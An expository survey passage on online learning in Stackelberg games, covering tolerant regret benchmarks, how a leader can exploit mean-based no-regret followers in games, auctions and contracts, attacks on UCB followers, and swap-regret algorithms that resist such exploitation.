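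The follower's benchmark has the same structure. Let A_ε be the leader actions that might look good enough to a leader who is unsure how the follower will respond. An action a belongs to A_ε if some response in B_ε(a) gives the leader at least the payoff it could secure against errors of size ε, less ε. Then

β₂ = min over ε ≤ γ of [ min over a in A_ε of max over b of v(a, b) + ε ].

For the two games above, with small δ and γ at least δ, the benchmarks are as follows.

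| | Stackelberg benchmark (leader, follower) | Tolerant benchmark (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.6, δ | 0.5 + δ, δ |
| Game 2 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 3δ |

If the players settle on Bottom and Left in both games, the leader earns 0.5 and the follower 0.6, so neither falls short of its tolerant benchmark by more than δ. But the tolerant benchmark is so weak in game 2 that a follower that earns almost nothing would still have low regret. A large γ can also lower the benchmark to allow for errors that the players had time to correct. In one of Donahue and colleagues' examples, raising γ from 0 to 0.05 lowers the follower's benchmark from 0.2 to 0.15, although the payoffs are far enough apart for the players to learn the equilibrium in a long game.

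### Why the leader should wait

Standard learning algorithms can fail even when measured against the tolerant benchmark. Explore-then-commit, one of the simplest, tries every action equally often and then sticks with the one that had the highest average reward. Suppose both players use it in this game, and the follower explores separately for each leader action.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0 |
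| **Bottom** | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |

The follower prefers Left in both rows, so the leader should play Top. But if the leader finishes exploring before the follower does, it has seen Left and Right equally often. Top has averaged 0.4 and Bottom 0.45, so the leader commits to Bottom. When the follower later settles on Left, the leader earns 0.5 instead of 0.6 and the follower 0.3 instead of 0.4. Each loses 0.1 per round for the rest of the game. This loss also counts under the tolerant benchmark, which equals the Stackelberg benchmark here.

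The leader can avoid this by waiting. It first plays each action long enough for the follower to find a good response, ignores its rewards from that period, and then starts to explore. Top now averages 0.6 and Bottom 0.5, so the leader correctly chooses Top. Donahue and colleagues also give a more flexible version, ExploreThenUCB. After the waiting period, the leader always plays the action with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward, which works even if the follower keeps switching between nearly equal responses. The leader needs to see only its own rewards, not the follower's actions. The follower may use any algorithm whose errors become small enough by the end of the waiting period.

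With m leader actions and n follower actions, both players then have regret of at most order

(mn log T)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

against the tolerant benchmark, provided γ is not too small. The exponent reflects how long the leader waits. Bringing the follower's errors down to ε takes about mn/ε² rounds, each of which may cost a constant amount, and errors of size ε cost up to εT over the remaining rounds. The two costs balance when ε is about (mn/T)^(1/3).

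No pair of algorithms can improve on T^(2/3) regret in general. In the games that Donahue and colleagues use to prove this, the players can learn the follower's true preference only by trying a pair of actions that lowers the leader's payoff by about 0.5 each time, and they need about T^(2/3) trials. They need a precise estimate of this outcome, even though it is bad for the leader, because the follower might prefer it, whereas a single learner needs precise estimates only for actions that are close to the best.

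Both players can achieve regret of order √T, even against the original Stackelberg benchmark, if a change of outcome never affects one player more than L times as much as the other. The leader's bound then includes a factor of L and the follower's a factor of L². This condition is demanding enough to exclude the Up/Down game, which is easy to learn with pure commitments because the follower's best response is better by a full point in each row. The follower gets 1 from both Up/Left and Down/Right, while the leader gets 2 and 3, so the game violates the condition for every L. Donahue and colleagues also obtain √T with a weaker benchmark that allows for each player's own errors as well as the other's.

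### Followers who know more than the leader

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a follower who already knows the rewards can make the leader's learning almost trivial or almost impossible, even when both players receive the same reward.

In the most favourable example from Zhao and colleagues, each player picks a point on a unit sphere in d dimensions, and the reward is θ · (a + b), where a is the leader's point, b is the follower's, and θ is an unknown point on the same sphere. Each player's best choice is θ, whatever the other does, so the leader only has to copy the follower. If the leader sees the follower's choice exactly, it needs a single round. If it sees the choice with noise, it can play the average of its past observations, projected back onto the sphere. After t rounds, the squared error of this average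 is of order d/t. The leader's loss in each round is half the squared distance to θ, so its total loss grows only like log T. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of order log² T for fixed d. A leader that saw only the rewards would have regret of order √T.

In the opposite example, the follower's skill hides the leader's mistakes. The leader picks a point a in a unit ball, the follower picks a number b between 0 and 1, and the reward is

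(1 − b)(θ · a) + b(1 − Δ).

The follower can always get a reward of 1 − Δ by choosing b = 1, and it does so unless θ · a is larger. The leader therefore sees the same response and gets the same reward for almost every action, and learns something useful only if it chooses an action close to θ. In 20 dimensions with Δ = 0.1, about one direction in 70 million is close enough. The tiny response regions of Peng and colleagues create a similar difficulty, because each failed attempt rules out only a tiny share of the possibilities.

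For a problem with d parameters, Zhao and colleagues prove that regret can be at least of order T^((d−4)/(d−2)), so reducing average regret to ε can take at least about (1/ε)^((d−2)/2) rounds. With d = 22 and ε = 0.1, that is 10 billion rounds. If the leader could make the follower choose b = 0, every reward would be a noisy measurement of θ · a, and regret would be of order d√T. They call this difficulty the curse of expertise and compare the leader to a self-driving car among alert drivers, which never learns that its lane changes are dangerous if the others always brake in time.

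Even when the follower's responses are informative, the leader may have to choose the right action to learn from them. In another of the paper's examples, the follower's response to one particular action reveals θ exactly. That action earns a mediocre reward, so an algorithm that always plays the action with the highest optimistic estimate never tries it and faces the same exponential search as before.

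### Followers who cannot see the commitment

A follower may know its payoffs but not the leader's current commitment. For example, an attacker may have to guess today's patrol probabilities from past patrols. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) models a follower that forecasts the commitment, plays a best response to its forecast, and then sees either the commitment or an action drawn from it. The forecasts must be calibrated, but the paper does not specify how the follower makes them.

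A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The weaker requirement here is that, for each follower action, the average forecast must be close to the average commitment over the rounds in which the forecast led the follower to play that action. The calibration error is the difference between the two averages, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the follower played the action. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a forecasting method whose error over any stretch of t rounds is of order 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors and an arbitrarily small constant, whatever the leader does.

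Against such a follower, the leader cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. In the Up/Down game, the follower plays Right only when it forecasts p ≤ 1/2. Because its forecasts are calibrated, the leader's average p over those rounds is at most slightly above 1/2, so the leader earns at most about 3.5 on average. When the follower plays Left, the leader earns at most 2. Varying the commitment over time does not help, although this can work against followers that only have low external regret.

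The leader can also secure the Stackelberg value in the long run, again by leaving a margin. If it commits to p = 1/2 − d in every round, any forecast that leads the follower to play Left is wrong by at least d. With a calibration error of r, the follower therefore plays Left in at most a share r/d of the rounds. Each of those rounds lowers the leader's payoff by an extra 2, so its average loss is at most d + 2r/d. This bound is smallest at d = √(2r). If r = 1/√T, the loss is at most about 0.28 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.09 over a million.

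A leader that does not know the threshold has to find it first. In Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm, the leader repeats each trial commitment, and others close to it, long enough for the follower's forecasts to adjust. It records the follower's most frequent response and searches for a good commitment that lies safely inside a response region. The leader's average payoff tends to the Stackelberg value if the optimal response region contains a small ball, but the bound on the shortfall after T rounds shrinks only like T^(−1/14), up to logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes about 16,000 times as many rounds. The leader also has to know how quickly the follower's calibration error falls, because this determines how long each trial must last.

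The search is slower still if the follower is calibrated only over the whole history, not over every stretch of rounds. Suppose the leader of the Up/Down game has played p = 1/2 for 10,000 rounds and then tests Up for 100 rounds. A follower that keeps forecasting 1/2, and breaks the tie in the leader's favour, plays Right throughout the test. Its calibration error over the whole history is only about 0.005, but the leader has learned nothing about the response to Up. The leader can compensate by making each test longer than the last. If the calibration error falls like 1/√t, a search with M tests takes about M² times as many rounds as against a follower that is calibrated over every stretch.

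## How a leader can exploit a no-regret algorithm

In earlier sections, the leader had to learn how the follower responds. If the leader already knows both players' payoffs and the kind of learning algorithm the follower runs, it can predict how the follower will react to a whole sequence of strategies and plan that sequence to its own advantage. In most models of this problem, the players move simultaneously and the follower reacts only to the accumulated history of play, so it responds slowly when the leader changes strategy.

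### Securing the Stackelberg value

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that the leader can earn nearly the Stackelberg value V per round against any follower with low external regret, whatever its algorithm. For every ε > 0, the leader can guarantee itself

(V − ε)T − o(T),

where o(T) is a term that grows more slowly than T. To do so, it repeats a single strategy close to the optimal commitment.

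Let x be the optimal commitment and b the follower's response to it. At x the follower is often indifferent between b and another action, and a no-regret follower could play either. The leader therefore plays (1 − δ)x + δx′, where δ is small and x′ is a strategy against which b beats every other action by at least κ. Each round in which the follower plays an action other than b then adds at least δκ to its regret. A follower whose total regret is R can play other actions in at most R/(δκ) rounds, which is a vanishing share of the T rounds.

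In the Up/Down game, the leader again plays Up with probability 1/2 − d. The follower then loses 2d whenever it plays Left, so it plays Left in at most R/(2d) rounds, and the leader's total loss is at most dT + R/d. Against exponential weights, R is at most 167 over 10,000 rounds, and the best choice of d, 0.13, limits the leader's loss to 0.26 per round.

A suitable x′ exists only if b is not weakly dominated, meaning that no mixture of the follower's other actions does at least as well as b against every leader action. For example, suppose the follower always earns the same from Left and Right, and the leader prefers Left. In the definition of the Stackelberg value, the follower plays Left, but a follower that plays Right forever has no regret, and the leader cannot give it an incentive to switch.

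### When the leader can earn more

In a constant-sum game, the leader cannot beat V by an amount proportional to T, because the excess would be the follower's regret. Deng and colleagues show that the same limit holds in any game where the follower has only two actions.

The Up/Down game shows why. Always playing Left would have changed the follower's payoff only in the rounds where it played Right. If the leader's average probability of Up over those rounds was well above 1/2, the follower would regret not having always played Left. The leader can therefore earn at most about 3.5 per round, the same limit as against a calibrated follower.

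This argument fails when the follower has a third action. Switching to Left throughout would also change the rounds in which the follower played the third action, and a loss in those rounds can cancel the gain in the others. The follower can have no external regret and still respond badly for thousands of rounds, though low swap regret would rule this out.

The leader can exploit this gap if the follower's algorithm is mean-based, a property that Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, introduced. Let σⱼ(t) be the total payoff that action j would have earned the follower up to round t. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if it plays action i with probability at most γ whenever

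σᵢ(t) < σⱼ(t) − γT

for some other action j. It is mean-based if γ tends to zero as T grows. Exponential weights, Follow the Perturbed Leader and the usual versions of EXP3 all have this property.

### A game with three follower actions

Deng and colleagues use the following game, but with a smaller number in place of 0.1. The leader's payoff again comes first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
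| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The leader profits only when it plays Bottom and the follower plays Right, but the follower switches to Mid if the leader commits to Bottom with probability q above 1/2. For q up to 1/2, the leader earns 4q − 2 against Right, which is at most 0.

Suppose the leader plays Top for 5,000 rounds and Bottom for the next 5,000, against a follower that always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far.

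| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Follower plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 250 | −2,500 | 0 | Left |
| 5,000 | 500 | −5,000 | 0 | Left |
| 5,500 | 0 | −4,500 | 0 | Right |
| 7,500 | −2,000 | −2,500 | 0 | Right |
| 10,000 | −4,500 | 0 | 0 | |

The leader plays Bottom from round 5,001. Mid is the best response to Bottom, but it starts 5,000 points behind Right and catches up only when the game ends. Left starts 500 points ahead of Right and loses that lead after 500 rounds of Bottom. The follower therefore plays Right for the last 4,500 rounds, and the leader earns 2 in each of them, for a total of 9,000, or 0.9 per round over the whole game. As the 0.1 in the table shrinks toward 0, Left loses its lead sooner and the leader's average approaches 1.

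The follower ends with no external regret. It gained 500 from Left while the leader played Top, lost 500 from Left afterwards, and earned nothing from Right, so its total is 0. No fixed action would have earned more.

Real algorithms commit to a single action less readily than this follower. Exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.01 spreads its play over several actions while their totals are close, which lowers the leader's average over 10,000 rounds to about 0.73. Most of the shortfall comes from the early rounds, before the follower settles on Left. With a learning rate of 0.001 over a million rounds, the average is about 0.88.

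### Planning as a control problem

A mean-based follower's next move depends almost entirely on its totals. Deng and colleagues treat these totals, divided by T, as a state that the leader steers. With N follower actions, the state is a point in N-dimensional space, which is divided into N regions according to which action has the highest total.

A plan is a list of steps (αᵢ, tᵢ), in which the leader plays the mixed strategy αᵢ for a share tᵢ of the rounds. Each step moves the state in a straight line, changing the coordinate of action j by tᵢ v(αᵢ, j). If step i stays within the region of action jᵢ, the plan earns the leader

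Σᵢ tᵢ u(αᵢ, jᵢ)

per round. Let U\* be the highest value that any plan can reach or approach. Deng and colleagues prove that a leader can secure nearly U\* per round against every mean-based follower, and that no sequence fixed in advance can guarantee more against all of them.

They also narrow the search for a good plan. Only differences between totals matter, which removes one dimension. The leader can merge consecutive steps in the same region into their average without changing the payoff. In the three-action game, 5,000 rounds of Top and 500 of Bottom give the same payoff as 5,500 rounds in which the leader plays Top with probability 10/11, or slightly more to keep Left ahead. So a plan needs to change direction only at borders between regions. Deng and colleagues conjectured that N steps are always enough if the leader can also repeat a cycle of steps on an ever larger scale, but they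 gave no method for finding the steps.

### How hard the best plan is to compute

The first negative result is from *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024). Unless P = NP, no algorithm can get within a factor 1 − ε of the leader's best total utility in time polynomial in the size of the game, T and 1/ε. But the proof only rules out efficiently distinguishing a best total of T from one of T − 1. It also assumes that the follower uses fictitious play, which always best responds to the history and does not guarantee low regret.

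Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) removed both limitations in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*. They show that any efficient planner playing against exponential weights must fall short of the best plan in some games by an amount proportional to T. These games encode a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2. The number of actions grows with T, but it can grow as slowly as any fixed power of T.

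In October 2026, *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis) extended the result to every mean-based algorithm whose γ shrinks fast enough. The extended result holds even if the planner may use mixed strategies and has to compete only with the best sequence of pure actions.

The proof uses the follower's late reactions to encode a graph problem. For each vertex of a graph, the leader has an activating action and a harvesting action, and the follower has a rewarding action. The leader earns 1 when it harvests a vertex while the follower plays that vertex's rewarding action. Activating a vertex raises the rewarding action's total and harvesting lowers it, so the leader has to activate before it can harvest profitably. For every edge, the follower also has an alarm action, whose total rises when the leader activates either end. If the leader activates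 two neighbouring vertices, the alarm action's total overtakes those of their rewarding actions, so the follower plays the alarm action instead and the harvest fails. To profit, the leader therefore has to find a large set of vertices with no edges between them, which is NP-hard even to approximate.

These are worst-case results, and they leave room for efficient planning in games with more structure.

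### Auctions

Braverman and colleagues began the study of how to exploit no-regret followers with a model of auctions. They cite evidence that bidders on the search engine Bing behave much like no-regret learners. In their model, a seller offers one item per round and decides which bids win and what they cost. A single buyer, whose value for the item changes at random, learns from past rounds which bids pay off for each value.

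In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half the time. The rest of the time it is worth either 1/2 or 1, with equal probability. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round. Instead, the seller lets the buyer bid only 0, which loses, or 1, which wins. A winning buyer pays nothing in the first half of the game and 1 in the second half.

| Buyer's value | Gain per win, first half | Gain per win, second half | Keeps bidding 1 until |
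|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 | round 2T/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | the end |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | the end |

A buyer with a value of 1/2 overpays in every round of the second half because its past gains keep its total payoff from bidding 1 above zero. The buyer always purchases between rounds T/2 and 2T/3 and purchases half the time in the last third, earning the seller T/6 in each of these two periods. The seller averages 1/3 per round over the whole game, a third more than with a fixed price.

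The seller can collect almost the item's full average value, here 1/2 per round, by offering more bids and carefully timing their free and expensive periods. The same auction works for every distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this to several mean-based buyers with values drawn from the same distribution. That case is harder because a seller who gives the item away carelessly may give it to the buyer who values it least.

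These schemes work only if buyers are willing to bid more than the item is worth to them. If they never do, the seller can still earn more than with a fixed price by lowering its minimum price over time. In the example, a minimum of 1/2 for the first third of the game and 1/4 afterwards earns 7/24, or about 0.29 per round. Buyers with a value of 1 keep paying 1/2 to the end because that bid has the higher total payoff so far.

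### Contracts

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler plan for an employer whose worker learns how much effort to put in. In its example, a success is worth 1 to the employer, who pays the worker a share α of it.

| Effort | Cost to worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

Medium effort becomes worthwhile for the worker at α = 1/3 and high effort at α = 2/3. The employer earns 1/3 per round by offering either share in every round, and no other fixed share does better.

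The employer can instead offer slightly more than 2/3 in the first half and nothing in the second. At the switch, medium and high effort each have a total payoff of about T/12. Without pay, high effort loses 1/2 per round and medium effort only 1/6. The worker therefore drops to medium effort and stays there until its total payoff reaches zero at the end of the game. The employer earns 1/3 per round in the first half and 1/2 in the second, an average of 5/12.

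Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that for jobs that either succeed or fail, some plan of this form is optimal against a mean-based worker, and that the employer can compute it efficiently. The worker in the example ends up with close to nothing, but in other cases both sides earn more than under the best fixed contract. When a job has more than two possible outcomes, the employer can sometimes do better by changing how pay varies between outcomes, and the best plan is unknown.

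The employer has to know when the game will end. If it switches too early, the worker stops making any effort. Switching too late means the game ends before the employer has collected the unpaid work. When the horizon could lie anywhere between T and a large multiple of T, no contract can guarantee much more than the best fixed contract for every possible length. The leader's plan in the three-action game also depends on knowing when the game ends. If the leader keeps playing Bottom after round 10,000, the follower switches to Mid and the leader loses 2 per round.

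### Smaller gains in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the leader's payoff above TV, called its surplus, cannot exceed the follower's regret. Against a no-regret follower, the surplus per round therefore approaches zero, but the total surplus can still grow. Planning is also much easier in a zero-sum game. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note in their work on complexity that if the leader predicts the follower's next mixed strategy and plays a best response to it in every round, its total payoff falls short of the best possible plan's by at most the follower's regret bound.

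Most work on this surplus concerns followers that use Follow the Regularised Leader. Such a follower plays the mixed strategy y that maximises

η Σⱼ yⱼ σⱼ(t) − h(y),

where η is the learning rate and the regulariser h penalises strategies that concentrate on few actions. With negative entropy as the regulariser, this is exponential weights.

Assos and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, solved a continuous-time version of the problem for exponential weights. The leader can do no better than play one fixed strategy x throughout. If the follower has n actions, this earns

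(1/η) [ln n − ln Σⱼ exp(−ηT u(x, j))],

which a standard convex optimisation method can maximise. The best surplus is at most (ln n)/η, or about 110 for three actions and η = 0.01. It comes from the time the follower takes to abandon its bad actions.

When play proceeds in separate rounds, the leader can also profit from the follower's adjustments. In a series of penalty kicks, for example, suppose the kicker gets 1 for a goal and −1 for a save, and the goalkeeper saves whenever they dive the right way. If the goalkeeper runs exponential weights with η = 0.01 and has faced the same number of kicks to each side, they dive left half the time. A kick to the left then earns the kicker 0 on average, but it raises the probability that the goalkeeper dives left next time to 0.505. The kicker now shoots right, which earns 0.01 on average and evens out the number of kicks to each side. Repeating this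 alternation gains about 50 over 10,000 kicks. A person would soon notice the pattern, but exponential weights uses only the total payoff from diving each way and ignores the order of the kicks.

*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) showed that both effects occur across this family of algorithms. Let N be the number of follower actions that are not best responses to the leader's minimax strategy. The leader gains a surplus of order N/η by repeating that strategy, and a surplus of order ηT by alternating between two strategies on either side of it. The second result holds if two of the follower's best responses earn different payoffs against some action in the leader's mix, which is true with high probability in large games with random payoffs.

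The follower cannot avoid both effects by adjusting its learning rate η, because a low rate makes it slow to drop bad actions and a high rate makes it overreact. The best compromise is η of order 1/√T, which still leaves the leader a surplus of order √T. This surplus matches the standard upper bound on regret up to factors that depend on the game, but those factors can be large. In random games, the guaranteed gain from alternation is ηT times a constant of order 1/(nm)⁶, and 1/(nm)⁶ is about two in a million when each player has three actions.

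### Noise and falling learning rates

Followers often estimate their totals from noisy data, and many lower their learning rate as they go. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) examines whether this protects them when the learning rate falls like t^(−ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1.

A falling learning rate does limit what the leader can earn by repeating one strategy. With exponential weights or the quadratic regulariser, the leader's surplus stays below a constant, because the follower's total payoffs grow fast enough to move it away from bad actions despite the lower rate.

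The leader can also profit from how the follower divides its play among equally good actions. In one version of matching pennies, the leader wants to match, and a match on heads pays it 3 instead of 1. If the leader plays heads a third of the time, both follower actions are equally good and the leader earns 1/3, the value of the game. Exponential weights then settles on an even mix, although the follower's minimax strategy is to play heads a third of the time. Heads would earn the leader 1 against the even mix, so the leader shifts slightly towards heads, by amounts that shrink over time to keep the follower near that mix. When the follower's average mix allows the leader to gain in this way, the surplus is of order T^ρ.

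Alternation still works under suitable conditions and gains order T^(1−ρ). At the common choice of ρ = 1/2, both methods give order √T, the same as without noise. The exception is when errors accumulate from round to round and the learning rate falls slowly, with ρ below 1/2. The noise then pushes the follower towards a single action, so it hardly reacts to the leader's moves. In matching pennies, this limits the surplus to order √T. With ρ = 1/4 and T = 10,000, the limit is 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

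### Manipulating UCB followers

A follower that sees only the payoff of the action it played has less information for the leader to overcome. One common algorithm for this case is UCB (upper confidence bound), which plays the action with the highest value of

(average payoff so far) + c√(ln t / number of times played).

Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, propose a two-phase attack on such followers. In the honeypot phase, the leader makes one target action very rewarding for the follower. In the trap phase, the leader switches to a strategy that profits from the target action, even though another action is now better for the follower. They assume the leader knows both players' payoffs and can see the follower's averages and counts.

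They test the attack in this game, where Left is the target.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Honeypot** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Trap** | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

With c = 0.2, the leader plays Honeypot for about 1,000 rounds and then switches to Trap. The follower's average for Left falls from 1 towards 0.45, but slowly, because it still includes the Honeypot rounds. Its average for Right stays at 0 because it has tried Right only once, so only the growing exploration bonus raises Right's score. After 3,526 Trap rounds, both actions score about 0.58 and the follower tries Right again.

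The simulations compare this attack with a leader that repeats the optimal commitment.

| Setting | Rounds | Attack earns | Repeated commitment earns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated 10 × 10 games | 20,000 | 2,107 | 9,897 | −7,789 |
| Security games | 20,000 | 3,058 | 3,048 | +10 |
| Game above, leader keeps playing Trap | 200,000 | 4,950 | 95,009 | −90,059 |
| Game above, leader returns to the commitment | 200,000 | 150,188 | 95,009 | +55,179 |
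| The same, follower detects changes | 200,000 | 94,482 | 95,009 | −527 |
| The same, follower runs EXP3 | 200,000 | 172,436 | 89,671 | +82,765 |

In the generated games, the attack reduced the leader's payoff by 79% on average, and the follower escaped after only two trap rounds. In security games, the leader gained 0.3%. Even a long trap does not benefit a leader that stays in it after the follower has left, as the third row shows. A follower that resets its estimates when its rewards suddenly drop escaped after three rounds, which eliminated the leader's gain. Against EXP3, the average gain was large, but results varied widely over five runs, and the trap lasted only about 14 rounds.

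The one large gain against UCB is also weak evidence about the trap itself. The Stackelberg value of this game is 10/11, which the leader gets by playing Honeypot with probability 1/11. Over 200,000 rounds that is 181,818, more than the attack earned. The repeated commitment did so badly because it leaves the follower exactly indifferent, and the follower played Left only about half the time. After the attack, the inflated average for Left made the follower favor Left under the same commitment, and nearly all the extra payoff came from those later rounds.

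Kocabay and colleagues prove that the attack beats the Stackelberg value if the leader's gain during the trap exceeds its loss while setting the trap. Here the leader gains 3,526 × 1/11, or about 321, and loses about 911, so the condition fails. The small perturbation that Deng and colleagues recommend would have been better for the leader. If the leader plays Honeypot with probability 0.12 in every round, Left is worth 0.032 more than Right to the follower. UCB then plays Right only about 430 times, and the leader earns roughly 175,600.

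## Algorithms that resist exploitation, and leaders who lack information

A leader could exploit the followers in the previous section because it knew their payoffs and because their algorithms gave old rounds as much weight as new ones. Against some other algorithms, no plan earns the leader more than about V per round. A leader that does not know the follower's payoffs may earn less than V.

### Swap regret

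In the three-action game, the follower ended with no external regret, although it played Right for 4,500 rounds in which Mid would have earned it 1 more each time. External regret misses this because Mid would have done badly in the first half of the game. Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action. If the follower plays jₜ in round t, and π is a rule that replaces each action j with π(j), then

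R_swap(T) = max over π of Σₜ [v(xₜ, π(jₜ)) − v(xₜ, jₜ)].

Replacing Right with Mid and leaving Left alone would have gained the follower 4,500, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round.

The leader's plan fails against a follower with low swap regret. As Hartline explains, such a follower starts a fresh record when it switches to Right. The leader plays Bottom in every round that record covers, so Mid soon looks better than Right. The follower then switches to Mid, and the leader loses 2 per round.

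Blum and Mansour built such an algorithm from ordinary no-regret algorithms. A follower with k actions runs k copies of one, one for each action. In every round, each copy recommends a mixed strategy. The follower then plays a mix α chosen so that picking copy j with probability αⱼ and following its recommendation also produces α. Suppose the copy for Left recommends Left 90% of the time and the copy for Right recommends Left 30% of the time. The follower then plays Left with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Afterwards, it gives each copy the round's payoffs, scaled by αⱼ for copy j. Copy j therefore learns mostly from rounds in which the follower was likely to play j, and its low external regret means that replacing j with another action would not have done much better in those rounds. With payoffs between 0 and h, total swap regret is at most 2h√(kT ln k).

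### Why the leader cannot beat the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues proved that against a follower with vanishing average swap regret, the leader averages at most V per round, plus a term that tends to zero. The proof groups the rounds by the follower's action. Let xʲ be the leader's average strategy over the rounds in which the follower played j. If j is a best response to xʲ, the leader could have committed to xʲ and drawn the response j, so the leader's average payoff in those rounds is at most V. The order of the rounds doesn't matter, because both players' payoffs are linear in the leader's strategy. If j is not a best response to xʲ, the follower would have gained by playing another action in those rounds, and low swap regret limits how much such rounds can contribute to the leader's average payoff.

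Hartline's version of the bound shows how fast the leader's advantage disappears. If the follower's swap regret is r per round, the leader averages at most V + Cr, where C depends only on the game. This follows from a linear program whose value is the most the leader can earn from a commitment to which j is within r of a best response. That value exceeds V by at most Cr.

In the three-action game, V = 0 and C = 2. The exploited follower had r = 0.45, and the leader earned exactly 0.9. Against the algorithm with k copies, the bound limits the leader to about 0.15 per round over 10,000 rounds and about 0.015 per round over a million.

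When the follower has only two actions, low external regret is enough to resist exploitation because it implies low swap regret. The follower can replace Right with Left, replace Left with Right, or exchange the two. Each single replacement means always playing one action, so it gains at most the external regret. Exchanging the actions gains the sum of those two amounts, so swap regret is at most twice external regret. Low external regret is also enough in constant-sum games, because there the leader's surplus over V cannot exceed the follower's external regret.

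C can be very large, as Hartline shows with this game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because the follower answers any use of Up with Right. But playing Left against Up lowers the follower's payoff by only ε. If the leader always plays Up, a follower with a swap regret of r per round can play Left in a fraction r/ε of the rounds, so C = 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, a regret of 0.001 lets the leader average 0.1. If the follower tunes the algorithm above for payoffs between 0 and 1, the algorithm guarantees regret below 0.001 only after about 5.5 million rounds.

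*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves a converse. If an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a leader can earn R/2 more than VT against it. In this game, the leader can reproduce the bad sequence, and the leader's payoff is half of what the follower would gain by applying the best replacement rule. A best responder gains nothing by replacing its action, so V is at most 0, but along the bad sequence the leader's payoffs add up to R/2. An algorithm with swap regret proportional to T is therefore exploitable in some game, though not necessarily in the one the follower is playing.

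### When the follower has private types

Low swap regret for each type separately does not protect a follower whose type changes and stays hidden from the leader. In an example from Mansour and colleagues, a seller offers an item at a price of 0 or 1, and the buyer decides whether to buy without seeing the price. The item is worth 1/4 or 1/2 to the buyer, with equal probability. The seller's best fixed commitment is to charge 1 with probability 1/4, so both types buy and the seller earns 1/4 per round.

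As in the auction of the previous section, the seller can instead give the item away in the first half of the game and charge 1 in the second. Each type runs its own no-regret algorithm.

| Buyer's value | Buys until | Average price over those rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | round 2T/3 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | the end | 1/2 |

The seller averages 1/3 per round. Mansour and colleagues give 3/8, but they assume that the low-value buyer keeps buying until round 3T/4, by which point its total payoff is already negative. Each type has only two actions, so its swap regret is low, and neither pays more than its value on average. But the two types pay different average prices, and no fixed commitment can make them do so when the seller cannot tell them apart.

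The buyer can prevent this by judging whole plans, which assign an action to every type. In the last third of the game, its plan is to buy only if the item is worth 1/2, although the price is always 1. Replacing that plan with never buying would have saved it T/12 in total, the amount by which the seller beats V. Mansour and colleagues call the corresponding measure polytope swap regret. When the follower mixes, its play can correspond to several mixtures of plans, and the measure uses the mixture with the least regret. They prove that a follower with low polytope swap regret keeps the leader from earning more than the Stackelberg value.

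Their method runs a swap-regret algorithm that treats each plan as a separate action. With 10 types and 4 actions, there are about a million plans. They left open whether low polytope swap regret is also necessary to resist exploitation. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced profile swap regret. Keeping this regret low is both necessary and sufficient to resist exploitation, and a follower can do so efficiently.

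### Choosing an algorithm without knowing the leader

Holding the leader to V matters to a follower only as a way to raise its own payoff. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) consider a follower that must choose an algorithm before it knows the leader's payoffs. The leader then plays optimally against that algorithm. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm earns the follower at least as much per round in the long run against every possible leader, and more against at least one.

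Exponential weights and Follow the Regularised Leader fail this test, while every no-swap-regret algorithm passes. The proof describes an algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run action frequencies that a leader can bring about. The leader picks its favourite from this set. Against a no-swap-regret follower, the menu consists of mixtures of outcomes in which the follower best responds. All no-swap-regret algorithms have this menu, so the follower's choice among them makes no long-run difference to either player.

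A follower can still do better against a particular leader by using an algorithm without low swap regret. Some of the free-fall contracts in the previous section left both the employer and the worker better off than the best fixed contract. A worker with low swap regret prevents the schemes that would hurt it, but also misses those gains.

### Two followers

The leader can secure nearly V against a single no-regret follower by moving slightly away from the optimal commitment. This can fail with two followers because they also respond to each other, so the natural benchmark is the leader's payoff when the followers play a Nash equilibrium between themselves.

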